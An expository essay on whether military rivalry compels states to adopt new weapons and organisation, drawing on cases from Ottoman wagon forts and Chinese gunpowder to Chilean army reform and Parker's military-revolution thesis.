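# Military competition among states as a force for technological adoption

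## What the claim is and the history it rests on

States compete militarily when they prepare for or fight wars against each other, so that each state's security depends on its strength relative to the others. Many historians and political scientists hold that this competition drives states to adopt new weapons and new ways of organising armies, because a state that does not will lose to one that does. The Ottoman Empire is an early example. In 1443–44 its armies met the Hungarian wagon fort, a line of chained carts that carried guns and sheltered gunners, and nearly lost the war because they could neither storm it nor get round it. By the second battle of Kosovo in 1448, according to Fuess (2020), in the journal *The Memory of Arabs*, Sultan Murad II had chained carts of his own, with gun-carrying janissaries (the sultan's standing infantry) behind them.

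Gábor Ágoston, a historian of the Ottoman army, writes in *Global Military Transformations* (2023), edited by Jeremy Black, that the wars of the 1440s "forced" the sultan's soldiers to copy their opponents. The dispute is about whether "forced" is the right word, for the Ottomans or for anyone else.

Even this clear case has a complication. The Hungarians had themselves taken the wagon fort from the Hussites, religious rebels in Bohemia who developed it in the 1420s, and Tóth (2026) argues in *The Wagenburg-warfare in the Army of King Matthias* that they adopted the carts but not the method. In the Hussite method, as Tóth describes it, crews tied the carts wheel to wheel, dug ditches and threw up earth banks around them, and packed guns and crossbows into a short stretch of wall to stop heavy cavalry. Men with polearms fought any attackers who got close. Once the attack had lost its order,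 the defenders opened the wall at the sides and counterattacked, with a small body of horsemen in the lead. At Varna in 1444 and Kosovo in 1448, the Hungarian wagons stood behind the army and mattered only after the main plan had failed.

If that is right, the Ottomans did more with the wagon fort than the people they took it from. It became the fixed centre of their battle line, while cavalry on the wings tried to drive the enemy on to its guns. Tóth does not analyse the fighting of 1443–44, so this does not refute the account that the Ottomans copied the wagon fort, but they evidently chose how to use what they saw.

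### How competition can spread a weapon

A practice spreads by *elimination* when rivals conquer or absorb the states that lack it. Users of an effective weapon can outlast other states even if nobody understands why it works. The process is slow and requires many states to fall, and a state's fall is weaker evidence of elimination than it appears. The Qing dynasty of China destroyed the Zunghars, a Mongol power in Inner Asia, in 1757. Timothy May, in Black's volume, grants that Qing garrisons outgunned the Zunghars but gives more weight to diplomacy, which kept Russia neutral and brought other Mongols over to the Qing side. The Zunghars also had cannon. To count a conquest as elimination, a historian has to show that the defeated state fell because it lacked the weapon or had too little of it.

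*Emulation* means that states copy a rival they judge successful. It can be very quick. In 1126 the defenders of Kaifeng, capital of China's Song dynasty, drove off an army of the rival Jin state with gunpowder bombs. The Jin returned the following winter with bombs made by captured Song craftsmen and took the city. Borrowed words are often evidence of emulation. The Ottomans called their wagon fort a *tabur*, after the Hussites' *tábor*, and *From Jan Zizka's and Jean Hunyad's tábor to the tâbur cengi* (2024) traces the tactic from Bohemia through Hungary to the Ottoman armies.

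A defeated state can copy its rival's weapons only if it survives the defeat. The Safavids of Iran had no firearms on the field when the Ottomans routed them at Chaldiran in 1514, but they could retreat to the Iranian plateau and scorch the earth behind them. Their shah then ordered fifty gun carts on the Ottoman pattern, and Fuess reports that a Safavid wagon fort helped to beat the Uzbeks in 1528. A state that copies a rival must also judge why the rival won, and it may judge wrongly.

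In *anticipatory adaptation*, a state changes before any defeat because its rulers foresee one. The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", meaning that foresight brings about the change that conquest would otherwise force. *The Firearm Revolution* (Fletcher 2026) describes a modest example, in which early modern governments worried about having enough gunmaking capacity to expand production in a future war. This route is the hardest to document because, from outside, a ruler who arms out of foresight looks much like one who arms out of ambition or fashion.

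Guns also spread in ways that had little to do with rivalry between states. Western Europeans got guns through militia service, then used them for farming, hunting and banditry, and later for protection against bandits. The fact that guns were common in a country therefore does not show that military competition spread them.

### How strong the claim is

In its mildest form, the claim is that *rivalry encourages adoption*: other things being equal, threatened states adopt new weapons sooner or more often than secure ones. A comparison showing that threatened states adopted them no faster would count against the claim. Andrade (2016) provides evidence for it in *The gunpowder age*, arguing that China innovated most in periods of great warfare and became vulnerable after nearly a century of relative peace that began in 1760. This pattern would hold even if Chinese rulers had always been free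 to do otherwise.

A stronger version of the claim is that *rivalry makes it harmful to refuse a useful weapon*. A state that goes without one loses battles or territory, or has to make concessions, though its rulers may decide to accept those losses. A state that did without the weapon for generations, beside armed and hostile neighbours, and lost nothing the weapon would have saved would be evidence against this.

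The strongest form of the claim is that *rivalry leaves states no real choice*. Rulers may dislike a weapon, soldiers may resist it, and diplomats may sign treaties against it, but states that hold out eventually adopt it or disappear. A single state that kept refusing a weapon under serious threat and survived would seriously weaken this version. So would two rivals that agreed to forgo an effective weapon both could build, and kept the agreement. A state that had never heard of the weapon, or lacked the copper to cast it, did not refuse it, so its fate shows what happens to states without the weapon but not whether states are free to refuse it.

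A defender of the strongest version of the claim can always explain away a state that survived without adopting a weapon by saying that the weapon was not really useful, the threat was not intense enough, or too little time had passed. Before looking at which states survived, a fair test has to settle how useful the weapon was, how serious the threat was and how long to wait.

Writers can easily slide from one version of the claim to another without noticing. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can fall into tacit determinism, treating technology as what drives events without defending that assumption. "The Ottomans had to copy the wagon fort" could express any of the three versions. The events of the 1440s don't show which version is right, because all three would lead us to expect an army to copy a formation that had nearly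 defeated it.

### Why weapons and organisation go together

On its own, an early gun was a poor replacement for a bow. Fuess notes that a professional archer could shoot six arrows a minute, while a gunner fired at most once, less accurately, and could not load on horseback. But the gun pierced metal better, and a man could learn to use it in a week, while an archer needed years. These advantages were useful only to a ruler who could raise a large number of infantry, pay them, and protect them from cavalry while they reloaded. In the Balkans the carts provided this protection, and further west large bodies of pikemen did.

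Ágoston's chapter in Black's volume also lists the personnel and supply system that supported Ottoman firepower: permanent corps of artillerymen, armourers, gun-carriage drivers and bombardiers; an imperial foundry in Constantinople and eighteen provincial ones; and powder mills that could make 600 to 970 metric tons a year in the sixteenth century. In an earlier article, *Firearms and Military Adaptation*, Ágoston (2014) also stresses that the Ottomans made their own weapons and munitions.

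The Zunghars had the expertise to make artillery but, without such a base, made little of it. In 1716 they captured J. G. Renat, a Swedish lieutenant who then supervised their artillery production. In seventeen years he produced at least fifteen cannon and twenty mortars. The Constantinople foundry cast two or three pieces a day in the 1680s and 1690s, a rate that would have matched his output in about two weeks.

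New weapons also changed the armies that received them. Kenneth Swope, writing on China in the same volume, notes that the weapons required new training divisions under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), and that the growing supply of money made it possible to replace hereditary soldiers with hired ones. According to the Dupuy Institute's summary of his view, the American military historian Trevor Dupuy thought that armies since the mid-nineteenth century had absorbed new technology successfully only with receptive leadership and close coordination of economic, scientific and military effort. The argument about competition has always been about organisation as much as hardware, because muskets are of little use without drill, pay and powder.

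*Adoption* therefore means regularly using a weapon or way of organising, as distinct from knowing of it, testing it or owning a few. In Hungary, for example, the army never fought in the Hussite way, although experienced mercenary captains in the kingdom presumably knew Hussite methods. Tóth therefore doubts that ignorance was the reason. He suggests the habits of an army built around cavalry, or a shortage of wagons with trained crews.

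The definition of adoption also affects how fast a state appears to have moved. The Ottomans apparently first used cannon in 1378. Some janissaries had arquebuses, early shoulder guns, in the first half of the fifteenth century. Only about half of the 10,000 janissaries at Chaldiran in 1514 carried them, but most of the corps did by the mid-sixteenth century. A historian could defend any of these dates as the point when the Ottomans "adopted firearms", and the earliest and latest are more than 150 years apart.

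### Gunpowder from China to Japan

Chinese alchemists recorded a gunpowder mixture in the ninth century, and Chinese armies were shooting fire arrows in the tenth. A military manual of 1044 contains the earliest known written formula for gunpowder. In 1132 the defenders of De'an used the fire lance, a tube on a pole that shot flame. Over the next century and a half, makers turned it into the gun by giving it a metal barrel and a projectile that filled the bore. The oldest surviving gun with a firm date carries an inscription from 1298.

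The Ming made the gun a routine infantry weapon, and Swope calls them the world's first gunpowder empire. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Gunpowder Age*, early Ming policy called for 10 per cent of infantrymen to carry guns, and the figure was 30 per cent by the last third of the fifteenth century, a level Europe did not reach until the mid-1500s. These are prescribed shares, so they are weaker evidence of how many guns reached the ranks. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the statement in Oxford University Press's case study *Is Gunpowder Responsible for the Modern State?* that Chinese armies made only limited use of gunpowder in battle.

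How knowledge of gunpowder crossed Eurasia is unclear. The Mongol conquests are a likely channel, though some scholars have argued that Europeans invented the gun independently. The English friar Roger Bacon described a firecracker in 1267, and the first European picture of a cannon dates from 1326. Cannon breached a European city wall for the first time in 1374. A century later Europeans had the matchlock arquebus, whose trigger lowered a burning cord into the powder, so a soldier could aim with both hands on the weapon.

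According to Fuess, the Ottomans and the Mamluks, who ruled Egypt and Syria, learned of firearms directly or indirectly from central Europe. Mamluk forces used a cannon at a siege in 1342, if the chronicles are reliable. In 1453 the Ottomans took Constantinople with the help of the largest cannon yet seen, although Ágoston points out that older stone-throwing engines, troop numbers and food supply also mattered. The wagon fort continued to spread east. About a century after the Hussites first used it, Babur, founder of the Mughal empire, won the battle of Panipat in northern India in 1526 with carts that his commander Mustafa Rumi had chained together "in the Ottoman style".

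By then guns were also spreading back towards China, where they had been invented. The Chinese encountered improved European cannon in the early 1500s and immediately began making their own versions in new sizes, keeping the name "Frankish guns". Portuguese travellers brought matchlocks to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543, during a long civil war, and warlords such as Oda Nobunaga soon armed large numbers of infantry with them. Japanese armies took matchlocks to Korea in the 1590s, where Ming and Korean forces eventually drove the invaders out. Japan then had more than two centuries of peace under the Tokugawa family, which ruled from 1603.

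### The rival accounts

The strongest version of the claim is that intense military or economic competition steers societies towards whatever technology wins that competition. Dafoe's theory, *military-economic adaptationism*, comes closest to this version. The *military revolution* thesis is older and concerns early modern Europe. Michael Roberts argued in the 1950s that tactical changes between 1560 and 1660 increased the authority of the state, especially its power to tax. Fletcher recounts that historians at first disagreed mainly about the dates, and that some now want to abandon the concept.

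Other scholars accept that rivalry matters but deny that it is enough on its own. Philip Hoffman, an economic historian, treats war as a tournament in which rulers spend resources to win a prize and improve their weapons through use, so some rivalries produce better guns and others produce very little. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, emphasises *adoption capacity*, the money and organisational flexibility a state needs to take up a military innovation. Kadercan (2014), in *Strong armies, slow adaptation*, points to relations between soldiers and civilian rulers. Another view is that states buy many weapons for prestige, to look like the powers they wish to join. If so, we can learn little about a weapon's use in war from its spread.

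These accounts differ on what should have happened to states that fell behind. If rivalry leaves no choice, such states should have changed quickly or disappeared; if capacity or politics decides, many should have survived for a long time with old weapons. The accounts also differ on how to explain the supposed refusals of firearms by the Mamluks, Ming China and Tokugawa Japan, which could be free choices, failures of supply or misreadings by later historians. They differ again on agreements between rivals to forgo a weapon, which the strongest version predicts will fail whenever the weapon is worth having. The same prediction now applies to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and to how long a state with armed rivals could safely keep people in control of them.

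## The case that rivalry leaves states no choice

The best-known statement of the strong claim comes from Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz argues that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after itself, whatever its rulers are like. A state that does this less well than its neighbours puts itself in danger. The reasoning comes from economics, where a firm that ignores a cheaper way of making its product loses business to firms that use it, whatever its owners want or believe. Similarly, Waltz writes, if some states do relatively well, "others will emulate them or fall by the wayside".

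Waltz predicts that the armies of the main rivals will come to look alike, even if their rulers aren't clever and some copy for good reasons, some copy in a panic, and some don't copy at all. His example is the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of trained officers who planned mobilisation and campaigns in peacetime. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, the major continental powers and Japan adopted the staff system. Britain and the United States did not, which Waltz attributed to their being outside the immediate arena of competition.

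Geography supports that explanation, because the sea and a large navy protected Britain, and the United States had no strong neighbour. Without such independent evidence, the explanation would be circular.

After Napoleon shattered its army at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806, Prussia lost about half its territory in the peace and borrowed heavily from French methods. After 1870, France in turn borrowed from Prussia. Both states survived their defeats, so the convergence that Waltz describes came about here through emulation, without elimination.

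### Dafoe's theory of selection

Waltz explains why rival armies should converge, but says less about where technology is heading over centuries or why inventors and engineers seem so free at work. Allan Dafoe addresses both questions in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Critics mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss claims that technology follows its own course and shapes society. Dafoe thinks a version of the idea is worth defending if someone can supply a mechanism, and he proposes military-economic adaptationism.

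The theory relies on selection, which always requires three conditions. First, states have to differ in the technology they use or in how they organise it. Second, those differences have to affect who wins wars or grows rich, and losing has to do enough harm that a ruler can't ignore it. Third, the winner's advantage has to last and spread, either because the winner takes the loser's land or because others copy the winner. The argument fails if any of these conditions is missing. Rivals with identical weapons can fight for generations without competition favouring any of them, and competition can't spread a brilliant general's methods if they die with him.

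Where the conditions hold, the theory predicts that societies will move over long periods towards whatever makes them stronger in war or production, even if few of their members wanted to go there. Societies that have little contact with each other should develop similar arrangements if they face similar competition. Values that get in the way of strength should weaken when rivalry is fierce and recover when it eases. Japan's long peace before 1853 and its rapid rearmament afterwards appear to fit this last pattern.

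The second of these would be the best test, but gunpowder cannot provide it, since the armies of 1600 resembled each other partly because they had learned from each other.

Historians who study a single invention closely tend to find evidence that seems incompatible with the claim that rivalry leaves states no choice. Engineers quarrel, patrons interfere, users find purposes that the makers never thought of, and a different design could easily have won. Scholars who stress these choices are called constructivists. Dafoe argues that they and the determinists can both be right, because they work at different scales.

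The wagon fort shows how a long-run outcome can be predictable even when individual decisions are not. In the 1440s, Murad II chose to put his carts at the centre of his line, while the Hungarians kept theirs at the rear. Nothing about the carts dictated his choice. Yet by 1600 the Ottomans, Safavids, Mughals, Ming and Japanese all had gunners on foot, in formations that suited their own troops. Similarly, suppose that each of a thousand workshops picks one of two gun designs by tossing a coin, and that armies with the better design win slightly more often and attract slightly more imitators. Anyone who knew which design was better could predict which would eventually be common, even without being able to predict any single toss.

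Dafoe calls the wider theory "sociotechnical selectionism". In this theory, some force always selects which technologies last. That force can be war, but it can also be law, religion, fashion or the tastes of a powerful group, and in those cases the constructivists have the better account. Military-economic adaptationism is the special case in which competition for strength outweighs every other force.

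This reconciliation limits what "no choice" can mean. The theory predicts only how a refusal will end, and by itself it does not predict when. It therefore does not show that a ruler is unable to refuse this year, which the phrase seems to imply.

### Changing before the defeat

Anticipatory adaptation makes the theory more plausible, and Dafoe's example of it is British electricity in the First World War.

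Before 1914, Britain generated much of its electricity in small stations that each served a town or a district. Chicago and Berlin already had larger networks, but British politics favoured local control, and many town councils owned electricity works that they did not want to give up. During the war, munitions factories needed far more power than the small systems could supply. Faced with the prospect of running short of shells, the government promoted bigger stations and connections between neighbouring systems, and the networks grew despite the political values that had kept them small.

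This is a good example because the councils, the engineers and the technology were much the same in 1913 and 1916, and the war was the obvious difference. But war also gave the government money and emergency powers, so the change may partly reflect the state's new abilities as well as its fears. The pressure also did not settle the matter permanently. In 1919 Parliament declined to let the new Electricity Commissioners force local undertakings to combine, and Britain began building a national grid only after an act of 1926, when the main argument was cheaper power for industry. Dafoe can count that as economic competition, but the theory then covers so much that it is harder to say what would fall outside it.

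### How much of the work conquest could do

Waltz observed that states die far less often than firms, which is a problem for his theory because it rests on an analogy between the two. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters.

Suppose that 10 per cent of states have a useful weapon, 90 per cent do not, and no state copies another. If states with the weapon disappear at a rate of 0.5 per cent a year and the others at 1.5 per cent, it would take about 440 years for 90 per cent of the surviving states to have it.

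The simplest way to work this out is to follow the ratio of adopters to holdouts. It starts at 10 to 90, or one-ninth, and has to reach 90 to 10, or nine, which is an 81-fold increase. Each year the ratio grows by the difference between the two death rates, 1 per cent. The number of years, t, is therefore given by:

e^(0.01t) = 81, so t = ln 81 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 440 years

Spreading a weapon by eliminating the states that lack it would take about 440 years, roughly the time from the first apparent Ottoman use of cannon, in 1378, to the battle of Waterloo. Few weapons stay worth having for that long. States that adopt the weapon are also eliminated, only more slowly. If the world began with a hundred states and no new ones formed, about one would be left by the time the process finished.

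Now ignore conquest and let the holdouts copy. Each year, 5 per cent of the states still without the weapon take it up. Their share has to fall from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, a ninefold drop:

e^(−0.05t) = 1/9, so t = ln 9 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 44 years

Including the conquests shortens this only to about 39 years. Even with a gap of 3 percentage points a year between the two death rates, conquest alone would take nearly 150 years to produce the same spread. Doing so in 44 years would require a gap of 10 points, and a typical holdout would then last less than a decade. Some times and places may have been that deadly for states, but a general theory of how technology spreads can't rest on them.

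The compulsion view therefore depends mainly on emulation. Conquest still matters, because one spectacular defeat can frighten a dozen governments into copying the winner, so imitation can be common even when few states are destroyed. But relying on emulation makes the argument more vulnerable. While a conquered state has no say in what happens to it, a state that copies has to notice its rival's success, work out what caused it, find the money, and win the support of its own soldiers and taxpayers, and it could fail or decline at any of these steps.

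### Three South American armies

The book *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (Resende-Santos 2007) extends neorealism, the school of thought that Waltz founded, into a theory of why countries imitate one another's military systems. Its evidence comes from archival case studies of Argentina, Brazil and Chile in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. If Waltz is right, the most threatened of the three should have copied first, its rivals should have followed, and all of them should have copied a military that had recently won a war.

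These countries make a convenient test because their armies had so little to begin with. Before the 1880s, none had a standard system of enlistment, training and reserves. As late as 1893, the Argentine war ministry reported that only 30 of about 1,400 army officers had advanced training or a degree from a military academy. Because South American governments hired European officers to teach their armies, it is fairly easy to tell what they copied and from whom. Resende-Santos's chapter *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* traces this copying through armaments, conscription, officer training and the general staff.

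Chile was the first to reform its army. Its leaders began while they were winning the War of the Pacific (1879–84) against Bolivia and Peru, because they feared that a war with Argentina was coming. In 1885 Chile hired a German mission under Captain Emil Körner. It opened academies for officers and sergeants in 1887, bought Krupp artillery and 100,000 Mauser rifles in the 1890s, and introduced universal military service in 1900. Between 1895 and 1913 it sent 130 officers to Germany for training.

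Argentina bought German rifles in 1889 and hired some advisers, but it kept essentially its old army for a decade after Chile began reforming its own. In 1896 Argentina's war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warned that it was "no longer possible to improvise armies as in the past". The two countries nearly went to war several times between 1898 and 1902. A German mission arrived in Argentina in 1899, and conscription followed in 1901. Brazil was the slowest of the three to reform.

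The historian Andrew Kirkendall reviewed the book for the *Journal of World History*, and Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009) reprints part of the review. Kirkendall thinks the book's main achievement is to show how much perceived threats from the other two countries motivated each of the three. They wanted Prussian methods because Prussia had defeated the much-admired French army. Even after winning wars they felt unsafe, because their victories had exposed weaknesses in their own armies and the land they gained had made their neighbours more hostile.

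Chile's reform is good evidence of anticipatory adaptation, and better than most, because Chile was winning a war at the time and had no defeat to learn from. The growth of the armies also fits the order in which Chile, Argentina and Brazil reformed. According to the Correlates of War project, a dataset on states and their conflicts, Chile's army grew from an average of 9,400 soldiers in 1870–99 to 24,900 in 1900–29, and Argentina's grew from 11,600 to 29,000. Both reached about two and a half times their earlier size, while Brazil's grew by about a third, from a larger base of 28,300.

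Rivalry may not be the only reason these armies grew, however. Uruguay was not one of the main contestants, yet its army grew from 3,200 to 8,500, proportionally as large an increase as Chile's. Uruguayan governments had armed revolts to put down, and a professional army is useful for that too. Booming exports were also giving governments across the continent money they had never had before. The countries with dangerous neighbours often had growing revenues, and three case studies can't fully separate the effects of the two. The book's cases are all countries that did copy, so a comparison with equally rich countries that nobody threatened would better show whether the threat was necessary.

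The delays are an even greater problem for the strongest version of the claim, that states must copy their rivals to survive. Argentina was among the richest countries in the world in the 1890s, and in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* Resende-Santos says it kept its old army for a decade for "other than financial reasons". Brazil's first two presidents after it became a republic in 1889 were soldiers who knew how poor the army was. Even so, Brazil put off reform for years because civilians distrusted the military, the national government was weak, and state governments were able to obstruct compulsory service. No one conquered it. Rivals in this region risked losing territory and lives but were in little danger of disappearing altogether, so these cases can show that threatened states tend to copy, but not that a state which refuses will perish.

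In 1895, when Chile's army already had German instructors, Peru hired a military mission from France, which had lost to Prussia in the war of 1870. This may have been sensible, because France had since rebuilt its army along Prussian lines and the two systems had much in common. It also suggests that a government's choice of model depended on more than the last battlefield result. How far adoption went beyond buying rifles and opening academies is uncertain. Research on the German mission in Chile has described an army that looked Prussian but had low morale and too little food and equipment, while some of its German instructors made money from arms sales.

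Evidence from East Asia further weakens the link between copying and compulsion. States there emulated China over many centuries, but Huang and Kang argue in *State Formation through Emulation* that the region had no balance-of-power system with regular threats to states' existence. Korea and Japan emerged as states between the fifth and eighth centuries, and Vietnam in the tenth, long after China. If states will copy a successful neighbour without fearing conquest, the spread of a practice does not by itself show that fear caused it. That claim needs separate evidence of fear, which Resende-Santos has for Chile.

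### What Dafoe concedes

Dafoe does not claim that competition is equally harsh in every age. Conquest is rarer today than in the centuries that supply most of the theory's examples, so a state that falls behind is less likely to disappear. By the theory's own logic, this should give governments more choice, unless economic competition or the fear of war puts as much pressure on them as conquest once did. Norms can also regulate war. When states accept limits on how they fight and hold each other to them, competition still rewards strength, but only the kinds the rules permit.

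He also concedes that selection stories are easy to make up after the event, and not only about states that survived without a weapon. If a weapon spread, someone can say it must have given an advantage, and if it vanished, that the advantage must have been too small. Someone free to choose whichever story fits can explain any history, including histories that never happened. Evolutionary biologists have long had the same trouble with stories about what an organ is for.

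Dafoe proposes making such explanations specific enough for evidence to contradict them. A writer has to say what competition is selecting, such as a weapon, an army or a whole state, and then show the process at work, in a conquest or in the records of a government that feared one. The writer also has to measure a weapon's advantage by something other than its spread, such as its rate of fire or its results in battle.

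Chile passes this test fairly well, since its fear of Argentina is on record and came before the reforms. Brazil, which reformed slowly, is a harder case. A defender of the theory could argue that Brazil was under less pressure to change because it was larger than its rivals and far from the quarrels of the Andes. That may well be right, but the evidence would have to come from what Brazilian leaders feared at the time, because the slow pace of reform is what the theory has to explain.

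## Gunpowder, fortresses and the growth of European armies

Historians who think that military rivalry remade states usually point to early modern Europe. In a 1955 lecture at Belfast, Michael Roberts, a specialist on Sweden, called the military changes in Europe between 1560 and 1660 a "military revolution". He argued that changes in infantry drill set off a chain of developments that led to the modern state.

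In Roberts's account, sixteenth-century infantry fought in huge squares of pikemen. Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the Dutch Republic's army in its revolt against Spain, preferred thinner lines of smaller units, whose musketeers fired salvos. King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden later did the same. Soldiers needed long training to move and fire in step, so a government that had paid for it had good reason to keep them on after the campaign. Commanders with reliable troops could run several armies at once, which took more men. Larger armies cost more, so rulers taxed more heavily and hired officials to manage the money.

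Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, checked Roberts's account against newer research and kept only part of it. Italian states already had permanent armies in small, standard units in the fifteenth century. Spain trained its recruits in garrisons for a year or two before they saw action, and in 1634 its supposedly old-fashioned infantry helped to rout the Swedes at Nördlingen. The dates are an even bigger problem for Roberts, because armies were already large before Maurice's reforms. Charles V had 55,000 soldiers when he besieged Metz in 1552, and Spain had 86,000 in the Low Countries in 1574.

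Parker agreed that armies had grown enormously but attributed the growth to the artillery fortress, a low, thick-walled fort with angled bastions, built to resist cannon. In the 1976 article, and at greater length in a 1988 book, he argued that cannon made old walls useless, so rulers built these fortresses. Attackers then needed far more men to starve out a town, and rulers needed more taxes and officials to keep those men in the field. This account fits the view that rivalry leaves states no choice, because each side's move gives its rivals a reason to respond.

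### Cannon against old walls

For about a century after guns first appeared in Europe, they did little damage to walls. Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, compares sieges to find out when this changed. The English took many large guns to Rouen in 1418, but the siege lasted almost six months, until hunger forced the town to surrender. From the mid-1420s, chroniclers begin to describe garrisons giving up because gunfire had made their position indefensible. Harfleur, in Normandy, held out for over three months against the English in 1440 but only seventeen days against French guns in 1449. The English had taken seven months to starve out Cherbourg in 1418. According to one English document, it was among a hundred strongpoints the French took in 1450.

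The guns had improved. In 1400 the barrel of a large gun was about 1 to 1.5 times as long as its ball was wide. By 1430 it was at least three times the ball's width, so the expanding gas pushed the ball for longer and it left the gun faster. With longer barrels, crews also no longer had to seal each ball in place with wet mud and wait for it to dry before firing. Makers began to dry gunpowder into grains, which burned more quickly, and some gunners thought this tripled its power. The price of cannon also fell by about a third.

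This is the best-supported part of the argument, because Rogers has evidence of the weapon's power that does not depend on how widely it spread. Guns can still be given too much credit. Parrott and Ágoston (2025), in *Introduction to volume III* of *The Cambridge History of War*, caution that besiegers often preferred to dig under the walls or take a town by surprise.

### Who built the new forts

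Italian architects built the first bastions around 1450 and had perfected the design by the 1520s. Thick walls packed with earth absorbed cannonballs, and their low height made them hard to hit. The bastions jutted out so that defenders could fire along the face of the adjoining walls, leaving attackers nowhere to shelter. Historians often call the design the *trace italienne*. Parker (2022) withdrew the term in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* after failing to find anyone who used it at the time, and it apparently dates from his own 1972 book.

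Rulers built the new forts where they expected an attack, in Lombardy, Hungary, the Low Countries and along England's south coast. Parker notes that the forts were missing from central France during its religious wars, and from much of Germany and the British Isles. This is good evidence for the mildest claim, that threatened states adopt sooner than secure ones. Rulers who built before an enemy arrived also showed anticipatory adaptation.

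However, threatened towns argued over whether to build the forts at all, because the work was extremely expensive and tore up existing streets and buildings. According to Parrott and Ágoston, many towns reworked or added to their medieval walls instead.

The forts could also protect small states. Cushing (2000), reviewing *The Military Revolution Debate*, edited by Rogers, describes Thomas Arnold's essay on the Gonzaga, the ruling family of Mantua, who used modern military technology to avoid falling under the control of larger powers. A weapon that helps small states survive can spread as other states copy it, while making it rarer for states to be eliminated.

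### From longer sieges to larger armies

To starve out a fortified town, an army had to surround it while staying beyond the range of its guns. It often needed a second line facing outwards, in case a relief army came. Each extra kilometre between a circular siege line and the centre of the town added about 6.3 kilometres of trench (2π × 1). According to a University of Oregon course page on the military revolution, the Dutch besieged 's-Hertogenbosch, which they took from Spain in 1629, with a ring of 40 kilometres and an army of 25,000. That is one man for every 1.6 metres, including those who were asleep, ill or looking for food.

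Long sieges alone cannot explain the growth of armies. Rouen held out for almost six months in 1418–19, and Guise for over a year in 1424–25, when armies were still small. Parker's argument must therefore depend on the length of the siege lines and on rulers being able to afford the men to fill them.

Parker estimates the total forces of the main powers as follows. The last Spanish figure covers only Spain itself, and a dash means he gives no estimate.

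| | 1470s | 1550s | 1590s | 1630s | 1650s | 1700s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 20,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| France | 40,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Dutch Republic | – | – | 20,000 | 50,000 | – | 100,000 |
| England | 25,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | – | 70,000 | 87,000 |
| Sweden | – | – | 15,000 | 45,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 |

The long-term growth of armies is hard to dispute, but its timing fits the fortress explanation badly. France's army hardly grew between the 1490s and the 1550s, even though France fought repeatedly in Italy as the new forts were spreading there. Spain's forces shrank by two-thirds between the 1630s and the 1650s, although the forts remained in place.

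John Lynn, a historian of the French army, tested Parker's explanation on French sieges. He examined the shape of the forts, the length of the siege lines, the number of attackers and defenders, and how long sieges took and how many lives were lost. According to Cushing's summary, Lynn found that economics, politics and strategy did more than the new forts to enlarge the army. In a separate essay, Lynn reduced the official totals for the army's size and still found a dramatic increase.

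Parker replied that the forts needed garrisons as well as besiegers. This is fair, but it changes the argument, because rulers had some choice about how many places to garrison, while the number of besiegers depended on the size of the ring around the fort. Simon Adams, another contributor to the collection, attributes the spread of garrisons to political and religious aims, as rulers used troops to hold down territory.

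The figures for the 1630s are also less reliable than they look. Parrott (1985), in *Strategy and Tactics in the Thirty Years' War*, compares paper strengths with the number of men present. In 1635 France sent 26,500 soldiers towards Flanders, but fewer than 10,000 remained by the end of the campaign, despite reinforcements in July. Parrott thinks the usual totals for the French army in this period, 150,000 to 200,000, are too high by at least half. Battles rarely involved many more than 20,000 men until the 1660s.

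### How war built states

Keeping these armies in the field strained every treasury. In 1596 Spain's secretary of war reckoned that the same number of soldiers cost three times as much as they had under Charles V, who had given up the throne forty years earlier. Spain borrowed against its revenues up to ten years ahead, but its unpaid soldiers still mutinied regularly. The Dutch spent an average of 13 million florins a year on their war with Spain in the 1620s and 19 million in the 1640s, yet they had no mutinies because lenders trusted the government to repay them. After William of Orange, the Dutch leader, became king of England in 1689, the English adopted Dutch methods of finance and could keep an army of 90,000 fighting overseas for years.

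The sociologist Charles Tilly based a general theory on this search for money. His *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) compares early rulers to racketeers who charge for protection against dangers that they partly create. To beat his rivals, a ruler had to extract men, food and cash from the people he controlled. To do that, he had to disarm or buy off local lords who could resist him, and employ people to assess taxes and keep accounts. The resulting tax offices, courts and police forces outlasted the war. Few of these rulers intended or expected to build a state.

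In 1522 Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris to fight Charles V. The French national debt reached 300 million francs by 1595, and by 1715 it was about 3 billion, roughly eighteen years of royal revenue. Taxes raised in wartime seldom returned to their earlier level.

Military rivalry may have forced European states to find money, but they developed different institutions to raise it. Brandenburg-Prussia was poor relative to the army it wanted, so it built a huge bureaucracy to fund one. The Dutch Republic raised high taxes with a small fiscal staff, because trade is easier to tax than land. Where subjects resisted strongly, rulers had to grant them rights and representative assemblies.

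Tilly also writes that before the twentieth century a state that neglected war "was likely to disappear". This is close to the strongest version of the compulsion claim, but the essay does not test it, and Tilly acknowledges that the argument comes with "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name".

The economic historian Richard Bean argued that better artillery made small states impossible to defend and so favoured large ones. Tilly objects that new forts soon cancelled the advantage, and that large but loosely organised states such as Poland and Russia lasted. Rogers's dates partly support Bean's argument, since about a century separates the first successes of siege guns from the spread of forts that could withstand them. In that time France took over Normandy and Aquitaine, and the Spanish monarchs used about 180 siege guns to conquer Granada in ten years. Rogers describes a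 loop in which guns brought a government more territory, the territory brought more taxes, and the taxes paid for more guns.

### Armies that rulers could not control

Parrott finds that the Thirty Years' War, fought mainly in Germany between 1618 and 1648, is nearly a counterexample to the idea that war builds states. Most of the powers involved could not raise or pay their own armies, so they hired contractors to do it. Albrecht von Wallenstein, who commanded the Habsburg emperor's forces, raised whole armies as a contractor, and his officers recovered their costs by forcing the districts they occupied to pay.

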